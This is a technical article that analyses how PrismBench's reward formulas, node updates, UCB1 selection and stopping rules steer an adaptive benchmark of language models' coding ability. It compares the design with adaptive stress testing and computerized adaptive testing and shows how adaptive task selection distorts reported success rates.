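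A charge makes more sense when a failed attempt does harm that a later success can't undo. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, sending the next one correctly doesn't fix the mistake. A flat charge of 1 is too small for this purpose, because a model that solves a very hard task after three wrong attempts still gets 22 of 25 points. An evaluator who cares about reliability could give the success reward only for a correct first attempt.

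That still wouldn't measure whether the model succeeds every time. Estimating pass^8 without bias takes at least eight fresh runs of the same task, but PrismBench usually generates a new task on each visit to a node. Eight runs at each of about 200 nodes, with six queries per run, would take about 9,600 queries, while the complete run on GPT-4o took 1,153. An evaluator can avoid most of the extra queries by repeating only the tasks where users would depend on the first answer.

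## How the reward steers the search

After each run, the search uses the reward to update the tested node's value and adds part of the reward to the nodes above. It then compares node values to decide where to test next and which branches to extend. Even a well-designed reward can therefore misdirect the search if these steps are flawed.

### How a reward changes a node's value

PrismBench updates the value v of the node it has just tested with the formula

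v_new = v_old + α(r − v_old)

where r is the reward and α, the *learning rate*, is 0.9. The value moves 90% of the way from where it was to the latest reward. Majdinasab and colleagues call this TD(0), after a method from reinforcement learning. The textbook version of TD(0) also includes the estimated value of the next state. Without that part, the formula is a running average that favours recent rewards.

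Suppose that a very easy cell starts at 0 and gets three runs, two clean successes and then a complete failure without crashes.

| Run | Reward | Node value | Plain average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 3 | −10 | −8.5 | 0 |

After the third run, the value is close to what a cell with only failures would have. If the failure had come first, the same three rewards would have given values of −9, 3.6 and finally 4.86. The order of the runs is random, but it determines whether this cell looks good or bad.

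Majdinasab and colleagues present the update as a way to smooth out outliers. How much it smooths follows from the weights. The latest reward has a weight of 0.9, the one before 0.09 and the one before that 0.009. If the rewards are independent and equally variable, the variance of the node value in the long run is

0.9² + 0.09² + 0.009² + … = 0.81 / 0.99 ≈ 0.82

times the variance of a single reward. A plain average of two runs would bring it down to 0.5, and an average of five to 0.2. With α at 0.9, the update removes less noise than one repetition would.

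A high learning rate makes sense when the measured quantity changes over time, because old results become outdated. The tested model does not change during an evaluation, so its first run in a cell is as informative as its latest.

Many node values are averages of only a few rewards. The search used about six queries per node and at least three per visit, so the average node had at most about two visits. A node visited once has a value equal to 90% of its single reward.

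### What the nodes above receive

PrismBench also adds part of the reward to every ancestor of the tested node:

v_new(ancestor) = v_old(ancestor) + γ^d · r

Here d is the number of steps between the two nodes, and γ, the *discount factor*, is 0.9. A reward of 15 adds 13.5 to a parent and 12.15 to a grandparent. This formula is new in the journal version. The preprint by Majdinasab and colleagues gives only the update for the tested node.

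Unlike the node's own update, this one doesn't subtract the old value, so the rewards accumulate. For example, suppose a very easy recursion node has a value of 4.5 after one clean success. If the model then solves three easy tasks in child nodes on the first try, each adds 9 and the parent's value rises to 31.5, even though the reward for a single run in that cell is at most 5.

The two updates also conflict. If the search tests the recursion node itself and the model succeeds again, the value falls from 31.5 to 7.65, because the node's own update moves it 90% of the way to 5. If three children had failed instead, the value would be −22.5, and another failure at the node itself would raise it to −11.25. A parent's value therefore depends heavily on how recently the search tested the parent itself, which is unrelated to the model's ability.

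The article is unclear about which nodes receive the reward. It describes the reward as travelling up the path that the search took, but elsewhere as reaching all ancestors, which can be many more when nodes have several parents. It also doesn't specify whether an ancestor's visit count, which matters in the next step, goes up when the ancestor receives a reward from a descendant.

### Choosing the next node

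To move down the tree, the search compares the children of the current node with a rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). PrismBench gives each child n the score

v(n) / N(n) + C · √(ln N(parents) / N(n))

and picks the highest. N(n) is the number of visits to the child, N(parents) is the total number of visits to all its parents, and C, the *exploration constant*, is 1.414. The second term is the exploration bonus for children with few visits, which also grows slowly as their parents get more. A node with two parents gets a slightly larger bonus than a node with one. If each parent has 10 visits, the difference is 14%.

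The search picks a child at random, regardless of the scores, 20% of the time in the mapping phase and 10% of the time in challenge discovery. If it decides at every step whether to pick at random, about half of three-step paths in the mapping phase contain no random choice (0.8³ = 51%). The preprint's formulas and the journal article's overview figure swap the probabilities of random and score-based choices, which would make 80% of the choices in the mapping phase random. The article's formulas and table of settings both give 20%.

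The search chooses among the starting nodes by a separate rule. Under the article's formula, it chooses evenly until all their values are positive, then picks each with a probability proportional to its value. The article's text instead describes a preference for low values, which matches the preprint's formula. With the illustrative rewards, this weighting would seldom matter, because one failed starting node keeps the choice even. A model that cleanly solves 83% of very easy tasks and fails the rest would have no failures among ten starting nodes only 16% of the time.

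Majdinasab and colleagues expect the search to return to surprising results and correct them with new tasks. In the mapping phase, the scores favour such a return only after a surprising success. An unlucky failure lowers a node's value from 4.5 to about −8.6, so the search moves to its higher-scoring siblings. If the parent has five children, random choice leads back to the failed node only 4% of the time. Challenge discovery starts from low-valued nodes and may return to the failed node later, but by then the mapping phase has determined which branches to extend.

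### Dividing a value that is already an average

In the original UCB1 rule, the first term is the average reward. Programs often calculate it by dividing a sum of rewards by a visit count, as PyTorch's selection score *torchrl.modules.mcts.PUCTScore* does. Others store an estimate of the expected reward and don't divide it, as in the tree search formula in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). PrismBench combines the two approaches. Its node update already produces a kind of average, and the selection rule then divides that by the visit count again.

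The table shows the effect on two very easy cells, one that the model always solves at the first try and one in which it always fails. The parents' visits stay at 20 throughout, so only the child's visits change.

| Score | 1 visit | 5 visits | 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved, PrismBench's rule | 6.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Always solved, true average | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Always failed, PrismBench's rule | −6.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
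| Always failed, true average | −7.6 | −8.9 | −9.2 |

Under PrismBench's rule, a failing cell becomes more attractive with each visit, rather than less as it would with a true average, because dividing a negative number by a larger count brings it closer to zero. Among several failing siblings, the search would therefore return to the one it has already tested ten times instead of exploring one with a single failure.

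If PrismBench rescales values so that none is negative, this reversal disappears and the division adds exploration. Without the bonus, the search would then visit siblings roughly in proportion to their values. That may suit a capability map better than UCB1, which sends nearly all visits to the best cell in the long run, but it would be a different method with different properties.

Dividing by a count makes more sense for a parent, because its value is partly a sum of its children's rewards, but only if the count includes the runs below that parent. The formula therefore affects parents and end nodes differently.

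### What UCB1 requires

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 for a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. After n plays in total, the gambler picks the machine j with the highest

average reward of j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n_j is the number of plays on machine j. As Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of slides on the method, spells out, the gambler first plays every machine once, because the formula has no value for a machine without plays.

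The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1. The bonus is large enough that, at play t, a machine's true average has at most a 1 in t⁴ chance of exceeding its observed average plus the bonus. Rewards that vary over a range R need a bonus R times as large.

The proof assumes that each machine's expected reward stays the same whatever came before, but it doesn't require rewards to be independent, either across machines or between successive plays of one machine. The expected reward is roughly constant for a single PrismBench cell, since the tested model doesn't change and each visit brings a new task, but it changes for a whole branch as the search adds harder nodes.

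PrismBench's constant of 1.414 is the square root of 2, the factor in the original formula. PyTorch uses the same value in its example of a similar score. It is a common choice, but it is meant for rewards between 0 and 1, and the illustrative rewards run from −11 to 25.

The mismatch can stop exploration. Suppose one child has a true average of 15 and its sibling has an average of 5 after a single visit. The sibling's bonus would make up the difference of 10 only when the logarithm of the parents' visits reached 50, which takes about 5 × 10²¹ visits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference would be 10/36, or 0.28, and the sibling's bonus would be 2.4 after 20 visits to the parents.

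PrismBench's extra division partly hides this problem. After three visits, it shrinks the better child's term from 15 to about 5, and the search then selects the sibling. So two departures from UCB1 partly cancel out as long as both values are positive. When the values are negative, the division draws the search back to known failures, and the bonus is too small to prevent this.

Even with the correct scale, the mathematical guarantee offers little at this budget. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of plays on a worse machine is at most

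8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

where Δ is the difference between its average reward and the best one. With 200 plays and a difference of 0.5, half the whole scale, this allows up to 174 plays on the worse machine. The rule usually does better than its worst case, but a few hundred runs spread over a large tree are far from the conditions in which it is reliable. Auer and colleagues ran their own experiments for 100,000 plays on at most ten machines.

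They also point out that choosing at random with a fixed probability sends a fixed share of plays to worse machines forever, and they recommend lowering the probability over time. Those plays cost a gambler money, but an evaluator who wants a map still learns from a run in a low-reward cell. When the bonus is too small, most of the exploration may come from the random 20%.

### When a branch grows

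After testing a node, PrismBench may add new nodes below it, but only if the node's value is at least 0.4 in the mapping phase (0.6 in challenge discovery) and its depth is at most 5 (10 in challenge discovery). A probability p_e determines whether the new node adds concepts or raises the difficulty, but the table of settings doesn't list its value.

The threshold explains much of the difference in tree size. In the mapping phase, the trees for GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20b grew to more than 150 nodes, while the tree for Llama 3.1 8B stopped growing at about 60 and covered only basic concepts and easy levels. A model that earns low rewards for any reason gets a small tree.

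What a threshold of 0.4 demands depends on the unexplained normalization. The preprint has the same threshold rule but doesn't call the value normalized. On the raw illustrative scale, a first run with a reward of 0.5 would be enough, so any clear success would pass. One simple way to normalize is to map the range from −11 to 25 onto 0 to 1:

rescaled reward = (r + 11) / 36

A clean success on a very easy task then becomes 16/36, or 0.44. After the first update, the node value is 0.9 × 16/36 = 0.40, exactly the threshold. If the model needs a single repair, the value is 0.375 and the branch stops there until a later run raises the value. The published setting, which is lenient on the other scale, is therefore strict on this one.

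### Whether penalty weights change the search

Majdinasab and colleagues divide their settings into two groups. Traversal settings, such as α and C, control where the search goes. Evaluation settings, which are the penalty weights, affect the rewards but "do not change the traversal behavior".

The penalty weights affect which node the search picks only through the node values. These values come from the rewards, so different weights produce different values and a different path. The paper's remark that heavier penalties make the whole evaluation harder implies that the weights affect the search.

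In the simplest case, a change to the reward reorders sibling nodes. Suppose two siblings have one visit each, and the model solves a very hard task only through the fixer and a medium task on the first try. The rewards are 17 and 15, so the search ranks the very hard node higher. If the evaluator raises the fixer penalty from 5 to 10, the rewards become 12 and 15, and the medium node ranks higher.

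Penalties can also stop a branch from growing. Suppose a model solves a very easy recursion task after three repairs. On the raw scale it earns 2, the node value becomes 1.8, and PrismBench adds nodes below it. If the evaluator doubles the penalty per extra attempt, the same run earns −1 and the value becomes −0.9. The search then doesn't extend the branch, and harder recursion tasks remain untested unless the search reaches them through another parent or a later run scores higher.

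Heavier penalties don't always have this effect, because normalization can reverse it. The table gives the node value after one visit for two runs, first with the published penalties and then with all four doubled. In the last row, the evaluator recalculates the range to −22 to 25 after changing the penalties. A branch can grow if the value is at least 0.4.

| Scale | Medium task solved through the fixer | Very easy task solved after three repairs |
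|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 6.3, then −0.9 | 1.8, then −0.9 |
| Range fixed at −11 to 25 | 0.450, then 0.250 | 0.325, then 0.250 |
| Range recalculated | 0.450, then 0.402 | 0.325, then 0.402 |

If the reward range is fixed, doubling the penalties stops the medium branch from growing. If the range is recalculated, the medium branch keeps growing, and the very easy branch, which had stopped, starts to grow. This happens because the worst possible reward falls so far that a success with many repairs gets a higher normalized reward. An evaluator who changes the penalties without knowing how the software normalizes rewards cannot predict even the direction of the effect.

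### When a phase stops

PrismBench ends a phase when node values have changed by less than a threshold over five consecutive checks. The threshold is 0.3 in the mapping phase and 0.1 in challenge discovery. Majdinasab and colleagues intend this rule to ensure the value estimates have settled before the next phase uses them.

The check depends on the same scale and learning rate. On the raw scale, even one extra repair changes a settled value by 0.9, which is too much. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same repair changes it by only 0.025, while a switch from clean success to complete failure on a very easy task changes it by 0.375. On this second scale, the check would mainly detect whether outcomes have flipped between success and failure.

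A node's value may be stable because the search has collected enough evidence about it, or only because the search has stopped visiting it. In the second case, the value can pass every check after a single unlucky run.

### Repairing the steering

An evaluator can fix the scale by rescaling every reward to between 0 and 1, using endpoints chosen before the run and kept the same when comparing penalty settings. Multiplying the exploration constant by the reward range instead has the same effect on selection. For the illustrative rewards, the constant would become 1.414 × 36, or about 51.

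The correctly scaled bonus is large. When a child's parents have had 20 visits, its bonus exceeds the full range of rewards until the child has had six visits, so the search would spread its runs almost evenly at first. Auer and colleagues tested a variant, UCB1-Tuned, that adjusts the bonus to how much the rewards have varied. Its bonus is at most about a third of the original, and it performed substantially better than the original in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a guarantee for it.

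True averages make better node values. To compute them, the program can replace α with 1/N(n), where N(n) includes the current run. The three rewards in the first example then give values of 5, 5 and 0, whatever the order of the runs. The selection rule should then no longer divide by the visit count. For a parent, the program can divide the discounted sum of rewards from below by the sum of the discount weights. It should store that figure separately from the results of the parent's own tasks, because only those results belong in the parent's cell of the capability map.

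Lowering α is the smallest change to the code. At 0.3, the long-term variance of a node's value is about 18% of the variance of a single run. But if nodes start at 0, a first run can't raise a rescaled value above 0.3, so no branch could pass the threshold of 0.4 after one visit, even with a perfect solution to a very hard task. Starting each node at its first reward avoids this. The three rewards would then give 5, 5 and 0.5.

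PrismBench could extend a branch when the model has solved the task often enough, regardless of repairs, and use the full reward only to choose among existing nodes. The penalty weights would then still affect which branch the search visits first, but would not directly affect whether a branch can grow.

The stopping check needs to change along with the averages. With rewards from 0 to 1, the fourth reward can move a true average by at most 0.25, so every node would meet a limit of 0.3 from its fourth visit on, however mixed its results. A better rule would stop testing a cell when the uncertainty of its success rate is small enough, but this takes many queries. Near a success rate of 50%, a margin of error of 20 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 24 runs. At six queries per run, the 1,153 queries of the GPT-4o evaluation would cover eight cells.

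## Choosing whether to reward success, failure or information

The more closely a search follows its reward, the more the choice of reward matters. An evaluator can reward success, failure or information about the tested model, and each choice sends the search to different cells.

### Rewarding success

A success reward suits an evaluator who wants to find the hardest level at which a model still works well. The search moves to harder levels while the model keeps succeeding, and it uses few queries on levels far beyond the model's ability.

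The mapping reward determines how far it climbs. With the illustrative values, and if every run is either a clean success or a complete failure without crashes, the expected reward is p(5w + 10) − 10. The term in parentheses rises by 5 per level, from 15 at very easy to 35 at very hard. Moving up a level therefore raises the expected reward only if the success rate falls by less than a quarter from very easy to easy, a fifth from easy to medium, a sixth from medium to hard and a seventh from hard to very hard. For example, a model that solves 80% of easy tasks has to solve more than 64% of medium ones for the climb to continue.

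Once a search rewarded for success finds the level with the highest reward, it keeps testing there. A weakness one branch away stays untested unless exploration happens to reach it.

### Rewarding failure

In the second phase, challenge discovery, PrismBench looks for such weaknesses. Majdinasab and colleagues define the reward as

failure reward = λ(1 − s) + η · n + β · h

where s is the share of tests that the program passed, and n and h stand for attempts and use of the fixer, as in the mapping reward. The former penalties are now gains. The third phase uses the same formula.

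The article's table lists the search settings for challenge discovery but omits the weights λ, η and β. Without them, a reader can't tell how heavily the search weighted wrong results, attempts and use of the fixer. Suppose, for illustration only, that the weights match the mapping phase's penalties for these, so that λ is 2, η is 1 and β is 5. As before, n counts the first attempt but not the fixer's.

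| Outcome | Failure reward |
|---|---|
| Solved at the first try | 1 |
| Solved after three repairs | 4 |
| Solved only through the fixer | 9 |
| Unsolved, one test in twenty failed | 9.1 |
| Unsolved, every test failed | 11 |

With these weights, a task that the model eventually solved through the fixer scores almost as high as one it never solved. A search for things the model cannot do would need a larger λ or a separate bonus for unsolved tasks. Crashes and wrong results now count the same, because the formula uses only the share of tests passed.

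The formula also has no difficulty weight, so it rewards failure on a very easy task no more than failure on a very hard one. Since models fail more often on very hard tasks, the search tends to drift towards predictable failures. The growth rule adds to this drift. A branch grows when its node value is high enough, and in this phase a high value indicates poor performance, so PrismBench adds concepts or difficulty to tasks that the model already fails. To find the cause of a failure, an evaluator would usually simplify the task until the model succeeds.

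Huang and colleagues deal with predictable failures differently: in their stated goal for ProbeLLM, failures of each kind count only up to a cap. With a cap of three, ten failures of one kind score 3, while nine failures spread evenly over three kinds score 9. The search can't optimize this score directly, so it approximates the goal with two branches, one that proposes questions on new topics and one that varies questions near known failures. A wrong answer key can make a correct answer look like a failure, so the program that writes the questions can search the web and run Python to check the answer key.

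### Likely failures and severe ones

Engineers who test aircraft and cars have used failure rewards for longer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, to find a sequence that makes the system fail. Lee and colleagues used it to look for mid-air near misses with prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions.

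Their reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in a failure
- a deduction if it ends without one, equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how close it came
- at each earlier step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance that the search chose

The logarithms matter because a thorough search can nearly always cause a failure. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can swerve into another's lane too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, the logarithms add up to −6.9. A crash that requires a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 gets −9.2, so the search earns more reward for the first crash, which is ten times as likely.

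Other versions of the reward change its terms. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adds a measure of severity, because the original reward treats all failures alike. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses a constant penalty for runs without a failure and an optional term that distinguishes between those runs.

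PrismBench's share of failed tests works somewhat like a miss distance because it separates a near success from a total failure. But its reward has no term for how likely a task is to come up in practice, and adding one can reverse which tasks take priority. Suppose a model fails 10% of very easy tasks, which make up 20% of user requests, and 90% of very hard tasks, which make up 0.5%. Failures on very easy tasks then affect 2% of all requests, while failures on very hard tasks affect 0.45%.

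Adding the probability term requires data on how likely each input is. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator outputs both the probability of the disturbances and whether a failure occurred. An evaluator of language models usually knows only whether a failure occurred, unless a company has records of what its users ask.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for cases where only the new one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. A developer could use the same method to check whether an updated model has become worse at anything, and it would filter out tasks that are too hard for both versions.

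### Rewarding information

An information reward favors tasks from which the evaluator should learn the most, whether the model passes or fails. The usual measure is *Fisher information*, which describes how much one answer should narrow down an unknown quantity, here the model's ability θ.

For the one-parameter logistic model introduced earlier, the calculation is short. As ability rises, the success probability P rises at the rate P(1 − P). The logarithm of the probability of a right answer, ln P, therefore changes at the rate P(1 − P)/P = 1 − P. For a wrong answer, ln(1 − P) changes at the rate −P. Fisher information is the average of the squares of these two rates, weighted by how often each answer occurs:

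I = P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P² = P(1 − P)

This equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², so the information peaks at 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%. That happens when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. On a task that the model passes 99% of the time, a failure would be very informative, but it almost never happens.

In the two-parameter model, a question's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the chance of success. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives this formula in applying the method to safety tests. A question with high discrimination can provide more information than one whose difficulty is better matched. For example, a question with a discrimination of 2 and a 90% chance of success provides 0.36, while one with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance provides 0.25.

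For a capability map, the evaluator wants to know the success rate in each cell, so the number of earlier runs matters too. After n runs, the variance of the estimated rate is P(1 − P)/n, and one more run reduces it by

P(1 − P) / (n(n + 1))

In a cell with a 50% success rate and ten runs, one more run reduces the variance of the estimated success rate by 0.0023. In a cell with a 90% success rate and two runs, it reduces the variance by 0.015, over six times as much. But the evaluator has to estimate the success rate from the same few runs. If the first run fails, the estimated rate and the apparent gain are both zero, and the search never returns to that cell. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every cell avoids this.

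### Three rewards, three tasks

Suppose a model solves 90% of very easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of very hard ones. The table uses the same illustrative values and the same two outcomes as before.

| | Very easy | Medium | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected success reward | **3.5** | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| Expected failure reward | 2 | 6 | **10** |
| Information | 0.09 | **0.25** | 0.09 |

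Each reward picks a different task. The failure reward picks the very hard task under any positive weights, because failures always earn more than clean successes and are most common on that task. The success reward's pick is less stable. It too would pick the medium task if the model solved more than 54% of the medium tasks, or if the base score were 10 instead of 5.

Twenty runs of the very hard task would produce about 18 failures for an analyst to study, compared with about 2 from the very easy task. The medium task measures ability more precisely. Twenty runs of it provide 5 units of information and a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 1.8 units and about 0.75 for either other task.

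The failure and information rewards are more closely related than they appear in the table. Suppose the reward for a failure is the evaluator's predicted chance of success, P, and the reward for a success is zero. If the prediction is right, the expected reward is P(1 − P), the same as the information reward. If the evaluator predicted 90% but the model succeeds 30% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, far above the maximum of 0.25 when predictions are right. This reward favours surprising failures over predictable ones, but it also favours broken tasks, which the model fails despite a high predicted chance of success.

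A designer can also combine several aims in one reward formula. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses tree search to plan stress tests of hardware. Its reward adds 20,000 for successfully measuring how the hardware fails, and subtracts 2,000 for a catastrophic failure and a further amount for any uncertainty that remains above a target. These numbers set how much risk a more precise measurement justifies, so the designer must be able to defend them. Running a separate search for each aim avoids having to choose such numbers, but the evaluator still has to divide the budget between the searches.

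### How computerized adaptive testing works

The best-developed method for selecting tasks for the information they provide is computerized adaptive testing, the educational testing procedure mentioned at the beginning. A typical test has six steps.

1. *Calibrate.* Many test-takers answer a bank of questions, and a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question, usually along with its discrimination.
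2. *Start.* The program assumes an average ability, often 0, and asks a question of about that difficulty or a random one.
3. *Update.* It re-estimates the ability from all the answers so far, taking the difficulty of each question into account.
4. *Choose.* It picks the unused question with the most information at the new estimate.
5. *Stop.* It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches a maximum length.
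6. *Report.* It gives the final ability estimate and its standard error.

For example, suppose the program starts by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that every question has a discrimination of 1. The first question has a difficulty of 0. If the model answers it correctly, its most likely ability rises to 0.40, and the program picks a question of about that difficulty. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to 0.07. The changes in the estimate become smaller as answers accumulate. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 41 questions if each has a 50% chance of success, but about 113 if each has a 90% chance.

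The method separates choosing a task from scoring it. The program picks a question because the answer would be informative, and this choice doesn't increase the credit for a correct answer. A strong model gets harder questions and may answer only half of them correctly, but its ability estimate accounts for their difficulty. Each choice also depends only on answers already included in the estimate, so the program can use the same likelihood formula it would use for questions fixed in advance.

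*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows why the share of correct answers would be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 73% of the full bank of medical questions but only 56% of those the adaptive test chose for it. Its ability estimates were much closer, at 0.97 and 0.84.

PrismBench's reported success rates make no such allowance for how the search chose the tasks.

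### What adaptive tests have saved

The medical study gave 38 language models a bank of 2,815 exam questions and then an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

The paper also reports that both tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order. The short test seems too imprecise for that. Several neighbouring models differed by 0.02 or less on the full bank, while a model's two estimates typically differed by 0.15. Errors of that size should have swapped at least a few neighbours, so the agreement may be overstated.

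Most of the saving comes from using a short test, whether or not it is adaptive. In the study's simulations, an adaptive test needed 58 of the 2,815 questions to reach a reliability of 0.90, while a random selection needed 89. Adapting therefore saved about a third of the questions compared with random choice, which is useful but far less than the headline reduction of 98.7%.

Hofmann and colleagues separate the two effects more fully in Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 language models, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training. With ten random questions, using ability estimates instead of plain accuracy reduced the average rank error from 20.0 places to 14.1. Also choosing the questions adaptively reduced it further, to the 10.1 places mentioned earlier. With 500 questions, adaptive choice barely changed the rank error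 (8.3 places instead of 8.4), but it still halved the random fluctuation between checkpoints.

The adaptive test also rarely selected faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, mislabeled questions appeared 0.75 times per 100 randomly selected questions and 0.01 times per 100 adaptively selected ones. An information reward without calibrated discrimination lacks this protection. A rule based only on P(1 − P) gives its highest score to a task that fails half the time because of an unreliable sandbox.

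In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. Their method, ATLAS, adds a parameter for lucky guesses and picks at random among the five most informative questions to avoid relying too heavily on one type. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 5,600 questions after filtering, 41 adaptive questions gave an average ability error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random ones. The gain was smaller on WinoGrande, another commonsense test, where 70 adaptive questions gave an error of 0.155 and 100 random ones gave 0.167.

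Other work extends what the test can score. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) uses the length of a model's reasoning as well as its answers, and needs fewer questions for an accurate estimate. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) handles scores between right and wrong, which would suit a coding test with partial credit. It is designed to rank models, so it asks more questions of close competitors and fewer of models that are clearly apart. It reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75 with 2% of the full budget, which means it ordered about seven in eight pairs of models correctly.

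### When the questions don't fit the model

All these savings depend on questions that have already been calibrated, which for the medical bank took the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. PrismBench generates a new task at nearly every visit, so no other model has tried it and its difficulty is unknown. An evaluator could calibrate whole cells by running other models on tasks from the same designer, but tasks within a cell would still vary in difficulty.

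A question bank can also be too easy. The hardest medical question had a difficulty of 1.44, and OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25 on the same scale. No question was hard enough to give o1 a 50% chance of success, so it answered 90% correctly and needed 73 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was close to the middle of the scale, needed 23.

Hofmann and colleagues describe a related problem with models stronger than any in the calibration group. Questions that every calibration model failed all get the same maximum difficulty, even if some are much harder than others. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test then has no basis for choosing among them. They recommend updating the calibration regularly.

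ATLAS offers some evidence on how quickly a calibration becomes outdated. Li and colleagues left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which has an unusual architecture, and calibrated a science test on the rest. The average error in estimated ability was 0.091 for the Mixtral models, barely above the 0.084 for a random group of models. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error rose to 0.126. The age of the calibration seems to have mattered more than the architecture, though the later models came from a limited period and the test covered only one subject.

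A few results from the new model can help. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's benchmark scores from those of earlier models plus a few of its own. For 27 newly released models, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 points with five and 2.6 points with ten. Some of that drop is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Still, the paper found a small test of the new model helped more than data on more old models.

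### Uneven abilities

Using a single ability score means assuming that a model which is better than another at one kind of task is better at the others too. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 on loops and −2 on dynamic programming. If the test mixes the two equally, the overall estimate is about 0, and the program keeps choosing tasks with a difficulty of 0. The model solves 88% of those on loops and 12% of those on dynamic programming. Half of all its answers are right, so the difficulty looks ideal, even though most of the results could have been predicted from the topic alone.

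Estimating a separate ability for each of PrismBench's ten concepts would reveal the difference. At 41 tasks per concept, this would take 410 tasks, about twice the number of nodes in a full run on GPT-4o. Statistical models with several linked abilities could share information between concepts, but those that Hofmann and colleagues tried gave worse results than estimating one ability per benchmark. Content balancing, which Li and colleagues recommend, is a less demanding precaution. It makes the program cover every topic, even when questions on one topic seem more informative.

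Active learning goes further and estimates the whole map of capability scores. Afkanpour and colleagues convert a description of each capability into numbers that place similar capabilities close together. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then predicts each capability's score from the scores of related ones, and the uncertainty in these predictions is used to choose what to test next.

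This approach needs no calibrated questions, but each step in their benchmark uses about 109 tasks to score one capability. At that rate, the roughly 200 tasks in PrismBench's GPT-4o run would cover fewer than two capabilities. To cover more, a coding evaluation of that size would have to use far fewer tasks per capability, which would make its scores much noisier.

The method also depends on scores changing smoothly between neighbouring capabilities. If the settings of the Gaussian process stay fixed, its uncertainty depends only on which capabilities the program has tested, so a surprisingly low score doesn't raise the uncertainty around it. A model that handles recursion and dynamic programming separately but fails when a task combines them could therefore keep a good predicted score for the combination. An evaluator who suspects such gaps can set aside part of the budget for a search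 that rewards unexpected failures.

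## How scoring choices distort the capability map

A search that is rewarded for finding failures runs many of its tests in areas where the model does badly. This helps find weaknesses, but the average over all the results then depends on the search as well as the model.

### When the search sets the mix

Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks in one cell and 30% in another. With the same number of runs in each cell, its average score is 60%. A search that spends 80% of its runs on the weak cell gives an average of 42% for the same model (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%).

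The remedy is to calculate a rate for each cell first and then average the cells with weights chosen before the run. In 100 runs, the weak cell would have about 24 successes out of 80 and the strong one 18 out of 20. The average of 30% and 90% is again 60%. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the 3.9 it would be if each cell had received 50 runs.

Majdinasab and colleagues combine all three phases in their main results tables, which group success by difficulty and by concept. Grouping by difficulty removes part of the distortion, but within each difficulty level the search can still pick more tasks on concepts the model handles poorly.

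A comparison of GPT-4o with Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model also among the eight tested, shows the effect clearly. The node counts below are sums over the article's charts of nodes by depth, which show averages over three runs.

| Level | GPT-4o, nodes | GPT-4o, success | Scout, nodes | Scout, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 15 | 83% | 30 | 84% |
| Easy | 36 | 73% | 46 | 66% |
| Medium | 44 | 42% | 126 | 51% |
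| Hard | 38 | 33% | 28 | 33% |
| Very hard | 87 | 29% | 5 | 29% |

Scout solves 56% of its tasks and GPT-4o solves 43% when every node counts equally, but the rates are 53% and 52% when every difficulty level counts equally. Scout's 13-point lead comes almost entirely from the mix of tasks, because 40% of GPT-4o's nodes were very hard, compared with only 2% of Scout's.

An evaluator can check for this distortion by calculating both averages. A large gap between them means the search's choices are affecting the result. Reporting the mapping phase separately also helps, although the search adapts to the model's results in that phase too.

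### When results decide how often to test

Averaging over cells works only if the rate in each cell is right, and an adaptive search can distort those rates as well. Suppose the model succeeds half the time in a cell, and the search tests that cell a second time only after a success. Half the time, the first run fails and the cell's measured rate stays at 0%. Otherwise, the second run either leaves the rate at 100% or lowers it to 50%, for an average of 75%. Over many such cells, the average measured rate is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%.

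If the search instead repeats the test only after a failure, the average is 62.5%, because it retests unlucky failures but not lucky first successes.

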